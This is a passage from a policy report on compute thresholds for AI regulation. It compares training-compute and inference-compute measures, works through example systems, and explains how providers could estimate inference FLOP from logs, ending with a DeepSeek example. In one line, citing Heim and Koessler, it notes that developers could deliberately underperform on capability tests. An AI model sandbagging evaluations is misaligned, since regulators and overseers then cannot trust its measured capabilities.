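Epoch AI's published count includes 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. The count stops at mid-2025, so the present number is certainly higher. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because extra inference may change the relationship between training compute and scores. Training compute figures are therefore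 least reliable for reasoning models, which matter most when testing whether a threshold misses capable systems.

Forecasts suggest that the number of models covered by training thresholds will grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. As more models cross a fixed threshold, those still below it fall further behind the frontier in training compute.

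#### What counts as the level of concern

Whether a threshold misses these systems depends on what regulators want it to catch. If they want to catch the most advanced models of the day, a smaller model matters only if it can match larger rivals, which can also use extra inference. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 46 times the European threshold. If each order of magnitude less training compute takes 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to offset, a model just below the threshold would need roughly 100 to 200 times as many tokens as Grok-3 to match it on the same task. Using that many tokens is affordable for a few important jobs but not for millions of customers, and the model's performance may stop improving before it matches Grok-3's.

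If regulators instead care about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the threshold looks weaker. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level, and extra inference reduces it further, so a model well behind the frontier could still have that capability. R1 reached o1's level with far less training compute than the threshold. OpenAI had a better model by then, but that doesn't affect whether R1 could help with an attack.

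California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves a wider gap. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate of training compute, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed it. Ord suggests that OpenAI's deep research product, based on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while using less training compute than that. Its underlying model probably exceeded the European threshold, so the product could be covered in Europe but not in California, which can't designate it individually.

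### What long contexts add

None of these cases shows that long contexts in particular let a small model catch up. Long contexts could help by letting a model read more material at once and work for longer without losing track of what it has done.

Current tests mostly measure whether a model can handle long inputs. AA-LCR has 100 questions, each with about 100,000 tokens of documents, and a model needs a context window of at least 128,000 tokens to get a score. In a newer Artificial Analysis test, models reconstruct what happened to a patient from medical records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. Gemini 4 Neon's high score on GraphWalks shows that a leading model can use several hundred thousand tokens accurately, at least on an artificial task.

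A high score on such a test doesn't show how much the long context contributed, because a system might have done as well by searching for the relevant passages. In τ³-Banking, another Artificial Analysis test, an agent searches about 700 policy documents by keyword and reads only what it finds. The documents total 195,000 tokens, so they would all fit in the context windows of leading models. To measure the value of long context, researchers would need to give the same model the same task and total budget, and vary only how much text it can keep in its context window.

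In Ruiloba Portilla's results for AA-LCR, smaller models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many output tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. But most of the tokens in this test are input. If a model wrote 10,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000, the total would rise from about 101,000 to 110,000, or by 9%. The smaller model also uses less compute per token if it has fewer active parameters, so it might match the larger one while using less inference compute in total.

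The stronger case for long contexts is that hard tasks often need many steps. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning doesn't seem to help models do many more of those steps in each forward pass, so harder tasks still require longer outputs. Long contexts probably matter most when an agent can't easily summarise its history or divide the work among subagents, as in debugging a complex system.

### How quadratic cost cuts both ways

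A training threshold leaves out inference compute, which grows with context length. A model with Llama 3.1 405B's design would use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate about 1.5 billion answers of 8,000 tokens each. If each answer were 1.65 million tokens long, fewer than 800,000 answers would use the same amount of compute.

The same growth means that replacing training with long reasoning takes a lot of compute. Suppose that each 14.4-fold increase in tokens continues to replace a tenfold increase in training compute, as it did in Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA comparison. This assumption is generous, because the comparison stops at about 8,000 tokens and models may plateau. For a model with Llama's design and a large enough context window, the compute for one answer would then grow as follows.

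| Further training replaced | Tokens in the answer | Increase in tokens | Inference compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 1 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| One order of magnitude | 115,000 | 14 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Two orders of magnitude | 1.65 million | 207 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,900 |

Replacing the first order of magnitude of training compute multiplies inference compute by 22, and replacing the second multiplies it by another 85. Well beyond the crossover, each further order would multiply it by about 207. Ord's 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would allow an answer only about 490 times as long. That would replace about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute, compared with about 3.5 if inference compute grew in proportion to length. A smaller model of the same family would replace less with the same increase, because its crossover comes earlier.

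A developer can avoid most of this compute by using many short contexts. Running 207 separate attempts of 8,000 tokens each takes about a ninth as much compute as generating one answer of 1.65 million tokens. Separate attempts help most when a program can check them, so the quadratic term limits developers less in programming and mathematics than on tasks that need one long chain of reasoning.

Going from 8,000 to 115,000 tokens multiplies the compute by about 25 in Qwen3.5, which combines full and linear attention. The increase would be about 50 times with full attention in every layer and about 14 times with only linear attention. Attention designs that use less compute therefore reduce the compute that a training threshold leaves out, but they also make it take less compute to replace training with long reasoning. As a result, a provider could report less inference compute than before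 for a system that had become more capable.

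## Choosing what a wider measure of scale should count

A regulator that wants to count inference after release must first decide which inference to count. It could count the most compute a system can use on one task, or all the compute the system uses in a year. It could use that figure alone, combine it with training compute, or measure money or energy instead. These choices can change which of two systems ranks as larger.

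### What a good measure has to do

Heim and Koessler judge possible measures by six features. Most of the comparison below depends on four of them: a good measure tracks risk, is easy to calculate, is available early (ideally before training), and can be checked by outsiders without revealing the provider's secrets. The other two are that the figure rises with the cost of development and that a developer can't lower it without weakening the model.

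Measures that are easy to use tend to track risk less closely. Heim and Koessler would therefore have a crude measure trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator, while a more precise one could justify burdensome duties. A measure that tracks risk poorly can still be useful as a filter.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that accounting rules shouldn't discourage companies from reducing risk. The paper covers model development, but the same problem arises with inference. If a provider has a second model of the same size check every answer for signs of misuse, inference compute roughly doubles, and a rule that counted all of it would give the provider a reason to drop the check. A definition should exclude such checks, but the exclusion should be narrow, or a provider could relabel ordinary reasoning as safety work.

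### Five candidates

In the formulas below, C is training compute, I is the inference compute for one task, and T is the number of tasks in a stated period. As before, N is the number of active parameters in a model, L is its number of layers, d is its attention width, and n is the number of tokens in a context.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Largest inference compute per task | I at the highest setting on offer, where I is the sum of 2Nn + 2Ldn² over every context in the task |
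| Effective training compute | C × (I/I₀)^(1/s), up to a limit |
| Training plus aggregate inference compute | C + T × average I |
| Aggregate inference compute | T × average I |
| Money or energy | Chip-hours × price per hour, or chip-hours × power |

I₀ is the inference compute the same model uses at a standard budget. The s in the exponent is the training-inference trade-off, the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

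### Three systems compared

The invented systems A and B used so far have no layer counts, so this comparison uses two new systems, also called A and B from here on.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Layers | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| Layers with full attention | All | All | One in four |
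| Attention width | 12,288 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per task | 32,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

The calculation assumes that each task fits in one context and that C does every task as well as B. It leaves out the work of C's other layers, which doesn't grow with context length.

A task on System A uses 1.28 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the parameters and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for attention, a total of about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. On System B, it uses 10¹⁷ FLOP for the parameters and 1.05 × 10¹⁸ for attention, a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁸. System C uses as much compute as System B for the parameters but a quarter as much for attention, a total of about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

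If each system handles a million tasks a day for a year, the five measures give these results, with training compute alone for comparison. The effective figures assume a standard budget of 10,000 tokens and a trade-off of 1.4. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | A |
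| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | B |
| Effective training compute, from tokens (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | B and C |
| Training plus a year's inference (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | B |
| A year's inference (FLOP) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | B |
| Computing cost per task | $0.01 | $0.80 | $0.25 | B |

System A ranks first only on training compute, the only measure in use. It is over the European threshold, and B and C are under it.

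Some of the other rankings depend on how long the regulator counts and how heavily each system is used. On training plus inference, A is ahead of B and C on the day of release, but B overtakes it after about two weeks and C after about six. If A handled 100 million tasks a day instead of one million, its inference for the year would total 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than B's.

C uses less than a third of B's compute per task, although the two are assumed to be equally capable, so a threshold of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task would cover B and miss C. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) lists methods other than changes to attention that can also cut inference compute without lowering performance, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and distillation into a smaller model. Giving C a lower figure than B is right if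 the aim is to save electricity, but a mistake if the aim is to find capable systems.

### Whether inference belongs in the measure

In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) argue that it is prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, because more inference can make up for less training. Policymakers who leave inference out risk underestimating what a model can do in the world.

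They also model mathematically how extra inference helps, treating a task as a chain of skills. If a language model has a probability r of completing a skill in one reasoning step, its chance of completing it within t steps is 1 − (1 − r)^t. When r is 1%, a hundred steps raise the chance to 63%. When r is 50%, ten steps already raise it to 99.9%, and the next ninety add almost nothing. If the language model never learned the skill, r is zero and no number of steps will help. The same amount of extra inference can therefore help much more on some tasks than on others.

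Erben and colleagues, who would leave inference after release out of a threshold aimed at developers, don't really contradict this, because they are asking who should answer for a system, while Ellis-Mohr and colleagues are asking what it can do. If strangers download an open model and run it for a week on one task, its developer neither knows nor controls how much inference they use. A company that sells week-long tasks on its own servers has complete control over that amount.

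The sensible way to combine the two views is to have whoever can control each figure report it. The developer would report the model's training compute, and whoever runs the system would report the inference budget. The largest American developers usually run the systems too, at least for the products they sell directly.

### The largest inference compute per task

Of the five candidates, this one comes closest to measuring what the training threshold leaves out. It describes what a customer can get from the system on a single job, and it doesn't change with the number of customers. The provider sets the limit and knows its own N, L and d, so it can calculate the figure before release, though not reliably before training. It can also raise the limit later without changing the model.

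The figure must be for the largest amount of inference a provider offers per task, not the average. Ord notes that a provider can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one, and that OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the version of its models that uses the most inference. Suppose System B's provider gives one task in a thousand the full million tokens and all the others 10,000. The average is then 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 500 times less than the largest task uses and well below System A's figure, so it gives no sign that B can do anything unusual.

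The measure tracks risk better than the annual totals do, but still only loosely. Pistillo and colleagues note that a long document or a high-resolution image takes more compute than a short prompt, whether or not the extra compute improves the result. They think regulators could get a more accurate picture of capability by considering the compute for a single inference, measured on a fixed set of prompts, alongside training compute. But they doubt this is practical, because developers rarely publish the data and researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability than about how training compute does.

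*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives four reasons why inference compute is not enough for regulating advanced agents:

- Researchers have studied how performance scales with inference for only a few methods, and others may behave differently.
- Several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other.
- One agent can store its results and another can pick them up later.
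- An agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training.

Parallel runs and stored results are the most serious of these for a per-task figure. If five companies each spend a million tokens on part of a problem and pool their findings, they use five million tokens in total, but no task exceeds one million. A provider could also keep the figure low for a single customer by ending the task and starting another from the saved notes. A definition can prevent this by counting continued work as one task. It can't do much about separate companies, although a training threshold doesn't stop them from pooling their work either.

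Outside checks are the weakest point. A cloud company can see that chips are busy, but not which requests belong to the same task.

### Converting inference into training compute

A single number that combines training and inference would let a regulator keep the existing thresholds. The conversion is

effective training compute = C × (I/I₀)^(1/s).

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 100 times the standard inference and s is 1.4, the multiplier is 100^(1/1.4), or about 27, and the result is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If s is 2, the multiplier is 10 and the result is 10²⁵ FLOP. The European presumption applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is well over the threshold when s is 1.4 but exactly on it when s is 2. If s is 1, the result is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law. The estimates discussed in the previous section mostly put s between 1 and 2, so the range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP fairly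 represents the uncertainty.

The formula also needs a limit, because extra inference eventually stops helping. If performance levels off at P times the standard budget, any larger value of I/I₀ should count as P. With P at 100 and s at 1.4, inference can multiply a model's training compute by at most 27.

The ranking can depend on where that limit lies. In the table above, System B ranks above System A, and with no plateau it would stay there for any s below about 2.5. But with s at 1.4, B has to keep improving up to about 22 times the standard budget, or 220,000 tokens, to match A. If its gains stop at 100,000 tokens, A is the larger system.

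The plateau depends on the method for choosing an answer from many attempts, as well as on the model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model gets one question right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Taking the majority answer from many attempts pushes the success rate towards 100% on the easier question and towards zero on the harder one, so the average settles at one half. If something can reliably pick out a correct attempt, more attempts keep raising both success rates. A regulator would therefore need a higher limit for programming and formal mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than for most other work.

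#### The proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend a conversion of this kind. They would treat a training threshold as crossed if a model's extra inference is worth enough training compute to take it over the line. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per request instead of the 10¹¹ they consider optimal. They value the excess at two orders of magnitude of training compute, which brings the total to 10²⁶. (They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

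The baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP is too low. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the usual proportion of data would have about 90 billion parameters, so it would need roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for a single token. The supposedly excessive 10¹⁵ FLOP is then enough for only several thousand tokens, which reasoning models already use on a single exam question. Under this rule, almost any reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the European threshold in normal use. I₀ has to be the compute for an ordinary task, and someone has to decide what counts as ordinary.

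Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that developers may rarely use heavy inference to avoid a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. They add that enforcement would be hard in mathematics and coding, where extra inference can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute. A regulator would have to watch models trained with 10²² FLOP, and hundreds of models already exceeded 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2024.

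#### The weighted sum

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a similar measure, a weighted sum of logarithms:

a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute).

They call the weighted sum a log C + b log I straightforward but imperfect, and give no values for the weights a and b. Taking the logarithm of the conversion formula gives log C + (1/s) log I − (1/s) log I₀. Apart from the last term, this is the weighted sum with b/a equal to 1/s. If s is 1.4, inference would get about 0.7 times the weight of training.

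But the last term matters. System A's model has four times as many active parameters as B's, so A uses about four times as much compute for the same short text. The weighted sum counts this extra compute toward A's scale, even though the model's size is already reflected in its training compute. In the conversion formula, the extra compute mostly cancels out because each model's I₀ reflects its own size.

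It is also unclear which inference compute goes into the sum. Elsewhere in the paper, the same symbol covers compute for all the tasks a model performs. Under that reading, a model would appear more capable whenever more people used it, so compute per task is the better reading if the sum is meant to approximate capability.

#### How the conversion does on the tests

Heim and Koessler considered a related measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They advised regulators not to use it for now and thought it was best suited to use inside companies. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance test to base it on, when to run the test or which prompting methods to allow. Developers could deliberately underperform on the test, and outsiders might need to see trade secrets to verify the measure.

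The inference conversion avoids some of this. If the regulator fixed s, P and I₀ in advance, a provider could calculate its result without running any capability test. But the three values set in law would still be uncertain, and each would be wrong for some tasks.

Heim and Koessler also mention the cruder option of setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower, as a buffer against future improvements made after pre-training. This would bring B and C into scope in Europe without anyone having to estimate s. It would also bring in every other model above 10²⁴ FLOP, most of which nobody runs for a million tokens.

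### Tokens or FLOP

"A hundred times the inference" is ambiguous, because processing a hundred times as many tokens can take far more than a hundred times the compute. When System B goes from 10,000 tokens to a million in one context, its parameter compute grows a hundredfold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, while its attention compute grows ten-thousandfold, from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. The total rises by a factor of about 1,000, from 1.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

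With s at 1.4 and no plateau, the choice of unit changes B's effective training compute more than fivefold.

| Unit for I/I₀ | Increase for B | Effective compute, B | Increase for C | Effective compute, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP | 1,040 | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 353 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

B and C do the same work equally well, and counting tokens treats them alike, but counting FLOP makes B look more than twice as large as C. The unit also has to match the evidence behind s. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 came from counts of output tokens, so putting FLOP into the formula with that value would overstate how much reasoning B did. At 10,000 tokens the two units give nearly the same answer, which is probably why the distinction gets so little attention.

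(A limit of 100 on I/I₀ would also remove the difference here, because both FLOP ratios exceed it.)

A token count alone is an incomplete measure of scale. A model that reads a million tokens of documents and writes one page has about the same token count as a model that reasons for a million tokens, so a definition should separate input from output. Some designs also do much of their computation without producing tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe models that reason in continuous internal representations, as well as diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage. A FLOP count would include this extra computation, but a token count would miss most of it.

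Splitting the work into shorter contexts also changes the compute but not the token count. If B processed its million tokens in 100 separate contexts of 10,000, the compute would fall to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for one long context.

The practical choice is to ask for both tokens and FLOP. Tokens are the better input for the conversion formula as long as models reason in text, and FLOP show how much hardware the task needs. A request for FLOP should include the formula, because published versions differ. For a million tokens of pure output, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula counts half as much compute for attention as the one used here, and would put System B at 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

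### Totals across all users

Aggregate inference compute is fairly easy to calculate once a system is running. Outsiders can check it more easily than a per-task figure because it corresponds to chips in use. It can't serve as an early filter because it isn't available before release.

Total inference compute also can't distinguish many light tasks from a few heavy ones. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. The total stays the same, although each answer may be much better. A company could move all its hardware from answering short questions to running long research projects without changing the total.

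Some risks still depend on total inference compute. Pistillo and colleagues observe that more inference compute lets someone run more copies of a model in parallel, which could help with market manipulation, personalised disinformation or attacks that flood a server with traffic. For these risks, it makes more sense to count compute by customer than by model, because one attacker's use would be too small to notice in the annual total of a service with hundreds of millions of users but would stand out among individual accounts.

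Adding training compute to the total gives a model's lifetime compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a formula for this from earlier research on how large to make a model when its developer also has to pay for inference. The formula counts six FLOP per parameter for each training token and two per parameter for each inference token, but leaves out attention. For System B, it gives 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and a year of use, a tenth of the true figure. The result is only about 4% too low for System A, which handles short tasks.

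Lifetime compute has one advantage. It includes all compute, whatever the developer calls it, so nobody has to decide where training ends. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model, trained across a worldwide network of computers, that used about four times as much compute for inference as for training. Separating training from inference would be even harder for an agent that kept learning from its work.

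It is a poor measure of capability, however, because inference soon dominates it. System A's inference compute would match its training compute after about 1.3 billion tasks, and System B's after only 4.4 million. From then on, the figure mostly reflects how much the system is used. The same happens with emissions. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that 137 million requests would produce the same emissions as training. A popular service receives more requests than that in a day.

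Training and inference compute also differ in cost. Inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes six, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reject the conclusion that three inference tokens cost as much as one training token, because chips often do less useful work per second during inference, and input and output tokens cost different amounts.

### Money and energy

A cost figure can include the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. The costs in the table above don't include this time, because they apply a training price to inference. They are therefore probably too low for long answers, but accurate enough to rank the three systems.

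Erben and colleagues found thresholds based on training cost feasible but little better than compute thresholds. Each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing, so a $7 million limit that corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP today would correspond to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years. It is also unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Both objections apply to inference costs too, with the added problem that a company that owns its chips decides for itself what an hour on them costs.

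Lawmakers have tried adding cost as a second condition. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cost condition would have been stricter. As computing became cheaper, that condition would have excluded more models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

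Cost is a poor guide to capability across developers, since a cheaper model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can outscore a more expensive one such as Claude Fable 5.2. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 defence of training compute thresholds, argues that spending and user numbers are less closely related to performance than training compute is. It adds that many of the alternatives can't be measured until after release, which is too late. The article also says that inference compute could be counted.

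Energy is also a weak guide to capability, because a more efficient chip uses less of it to produce the same answer. Outsiders can meter a data centre's electricity, but they can't easily tell which model used it. For environmental policy, though, energy is the quantity that matters, and a measure that left out inference would miss most of it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that inference made up 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, before reasoning models existed.

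### Matching the measure to the purpose

A regulator looking for systems that could be dangerous on a few important tasks should ask for two separate figures, training compute and the largest inference budget per task. The budget should be given in tokens, split into input and output, with FLOP alongside. With separate figures, the law doesn't need to set a value for s. The regulator would notice System A for its training, and B and C for their million tokens. Officials could still use the conversion formula, with a range of values for s, to decide which systems below the training threshold to test first. Those tests would have to use the declared budget.

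For a regulator worried about reach, the number of users or tasks is a more direct measure than any compute figure. System B uses as much compute on one million tasks as System A does on 75 million, so aggregate compute would give a specialist tool used by a few laboratories the same weight as a service used by a whole country. Aggregate compute is better suited to measuring capacity, such as how much automated work a company or a single customer could do at once.

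Lifetime compute is worth reserving for systems that never stop learning. A training threshold would be hard to apply to them because there would be no finished model to measure. Energy use suits environmental reporting. Money is most useful for deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty, after another measure has identified the systems it should cover.

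## Estimating inference compute from a provider's records

A provider that must declare its inference compute can estimate it from logs of the tokens its models processed and logs of the chips they ran on. Large companies probably have both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research, says they likely track compute meticulously to manage costs. Sorting that compute by use is harder, for example separating what a company's own agents use from what goes to serving customers.

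### Two methods for training compute

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute in their study for the Joint Research Centre. The hardware method is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic, typically 20% to 60% in training. The parameter method estimates training compute as six FLOP per active parameter per training token.

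For Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If utilisation was 40%, the chips did 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day and needed 67 days to reach the total, which is within the two to four months a large training run usually takes.

The two methods usually agree within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. Across 23 models with enough published detail to use both, their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

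Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design or data. Its main drawback is that it can't show how many FLOP each technique used. In their guidance, they nevertheless ask providers for both estimates and combine them with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller one.

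Their framework covers only training, as Ansari points out. For inference, the parameter method should be the first choice, because utilisation varies far more than in training and providers that charge by the token already count tokens.

### Adding up a year's tokens

To use the parameter method for inference, a provider needs these records for each model:

- the number of active parameters, N;
- the attention design, including the number of full-attention layers, L, and the attention width, d;
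- the number of tokens prefilled, P, and generated, G;
- the number of tokens read from the cache;
- the context length at which the model processed each new token;
- the number of samples, or separate attempts, per task.

For a model with full attention, a year's inference compute is then

2N(P + G) + 4LdS,

where S is the sum of the context lengths at which the model processed all its new tokens. For a single uncached request of n tokens, S is about n²/2, which gives the quadratic term used earlier. Layers with other attention designs need their own terms. In a layer with a sliding window, for instance, no token adds more than the window's length to S.

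Cached tokens don't count towards P, but they raise S by lengthening the context of every new token. If an agent sends 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones, the new ones add about 100 million to S. Applying 2Ldn² to the whole request would overstate the attention compute by a factor of about 50.

The annual total can be calculated without the number of samples, because P and G already include every sample. The number does matter for the largest inference compute per task, which the provider can calculate only by grouping requests by task. If a system generates 16 answers of 2,000 tokens each from one 10,000-token prompt, and the samples share a cache, the task has 10,000 prefilled tokens and 32,000 generated ones.

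### Why the average length is not enough

Customers' bills usually contain the token counts but not S, and an estimate of S based on the average request length can be far off. The table compares two mixes of a million uncached requests, for a model with Llama 3.1 405B's design and a million-token context window.

| | Even mix | Uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million of 10,000 tokens | 990,000 of 5,000 tokens and 10,000 of 505,000 |
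| Average length (tokens) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute for parameters (FLOP) | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| Compute for attention (FLOP) | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.06 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²² |

The uneven mix takes 2.2 times as much compute, almost entirely because of the 1% of requests that are very long. A provider with this traffic that estimated its compute from the average request length alone would declare less than half of its true total. For Qwen3.5, the uneven mix takes 2.7 times as much compute, even though three-quarters of the model's layers use linear attention.

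The serving software can calculate S exactly by adding the current context length to a running total whenever the model processes a token. A provider that doesn't want to do this can instead report how many new tokens its models processed in each band of context length, such as 8,000 to 16,000 and 16,000 to 32,000. Attention compute can then be estimated by assuming that every token was at the bottom of its band, for a low estimate, or at the top, for a high one. If each band's upper limit is twice its lower limit, the high estimate is twice the low one.

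### Why chip-hours and FLOP diverge

The hardware formula also works for inference, but prefill and decode must be calculated separately because their utilisation differs. In Epoch AI's model of inference economics, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters running on H100 chips reaches about 17% utilisation in decode and probably 50% or more in prefill. At practical speeds and short contexts, utilisation can be three to five times lower in decode than in prefill.

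The 17% utilisation figure depends on which speed counts as the peak, so a standard has to specify that speed. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 can sustain only 70% of its advertised speed, and its cost calculation appears to measure utilisation against that lower figure. Relative to the advertised speed, utilisation would be about 12%.

Decode makes little use of a chip's arithmetic units because the chip spends most of its time moving data. *RAPID-Serve* (2026), a paper on sharing a chip between prefill and decode, found that decode ran at a similar speed with half the computing resources. Decode doesn't use all of the chip's memory bandwidth either. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip for decode, measured H100s using only 32% of their peak memory bandwidth when several decoded together.

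Long contexts can reduce utilisation further. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, while Llama 3.1 405B does about 16 FLOP of attention per byte of cache, so decode utilisation can't exceed about 5% when attention dominates the work. Without shared key-value heads, the limit would be below 1%.

Utilisation also depends on software. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of running an audio model on one H100. Utilisation was 0.096% with basic software and 9.95% with software that processes many requests together, so the basic software needed about a hundred times as many chip-hours for the same output. Estimating FLOP from those chip-hours at a standard utilisation of 30% would overstate it about 300-fold for the basic software and threefold for the other.

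Utilisation can also change within weeks. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that engineers improved the performance of DeepSeek's V4 model on AMD chips more than a hundredfold within 26 days of the model's release. A provider needs to measure utilisation for each reporting period, or more often after a major software change.

#### Where the utilisation figure comes from

A provider that estimated its FLOP from the "GPU utilisation" reading in ordinary monitoring software would overstate it, because the reading can stay high while the arithmetic units wait for data. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a chip can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work.

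The right figure for the hardware method is model FLOP utilisation, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines as tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak speed. But this makes the method circular. If a provider puts its own model FLOP utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and leaves tokens × FLOP per token, which is the parameter method. The two estimates will therefore agree exactly, even if the provider used the wrong number of parameters.

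An independent estimate needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as hardware counters that record the operations performed or benchmarks on similar chips and workloads. Theory alone is a poor substitute for these measurements. When Epoch AI compared a later model of inference with real tests, the model's uncalibrated predictions of speed were five times too high on average.

As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many systems now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so their logs already record chip-hours separately for each phase. Other systems use idle arithmetic time during decode to run prefill for other requests. The same chip-hours then cover both phases, so the provider has to use one utilisation rate for the mixture.

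### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published enough data to apply both methods to the same real workload. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours of service on 27 and 28 February 2025. The company's models received 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion from the cache, and generated 168 billion. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak arithmetic speed.

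By the parameter method, processing the 266 billion prefilled tokens and 168 billion generated tokens took 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, since each token passed through 37 billion active parameters. V3 and R1 share a design with 61 layers and 128 heads per layer. In decode, both models compare tokens in a compressed form that makes the cache much smaller but uses 512 numbers per head instead of 128. Epoch AI notes that this quadruples the attention arithmetic. The average context for a generated token was 4,989 tokens. DeepSeek doesn't give an average for prefill, so the calculation below assumes 5,000.

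For the hardware method, DeepSeek's prefill speed of about 73,700 input tokens per second per server, including cached tokens, implies that roughly 95 servers handled prefill and 131 handled decode. (Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives throughput per server, which fits the totals, though the overview's wording could suggest that the speed is per chip.) *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning inference without running it on real chips, took the H100 utilisation rates used here from published benchmarks. The peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers.

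| | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 266 billion | 168 billion | 434 billion |
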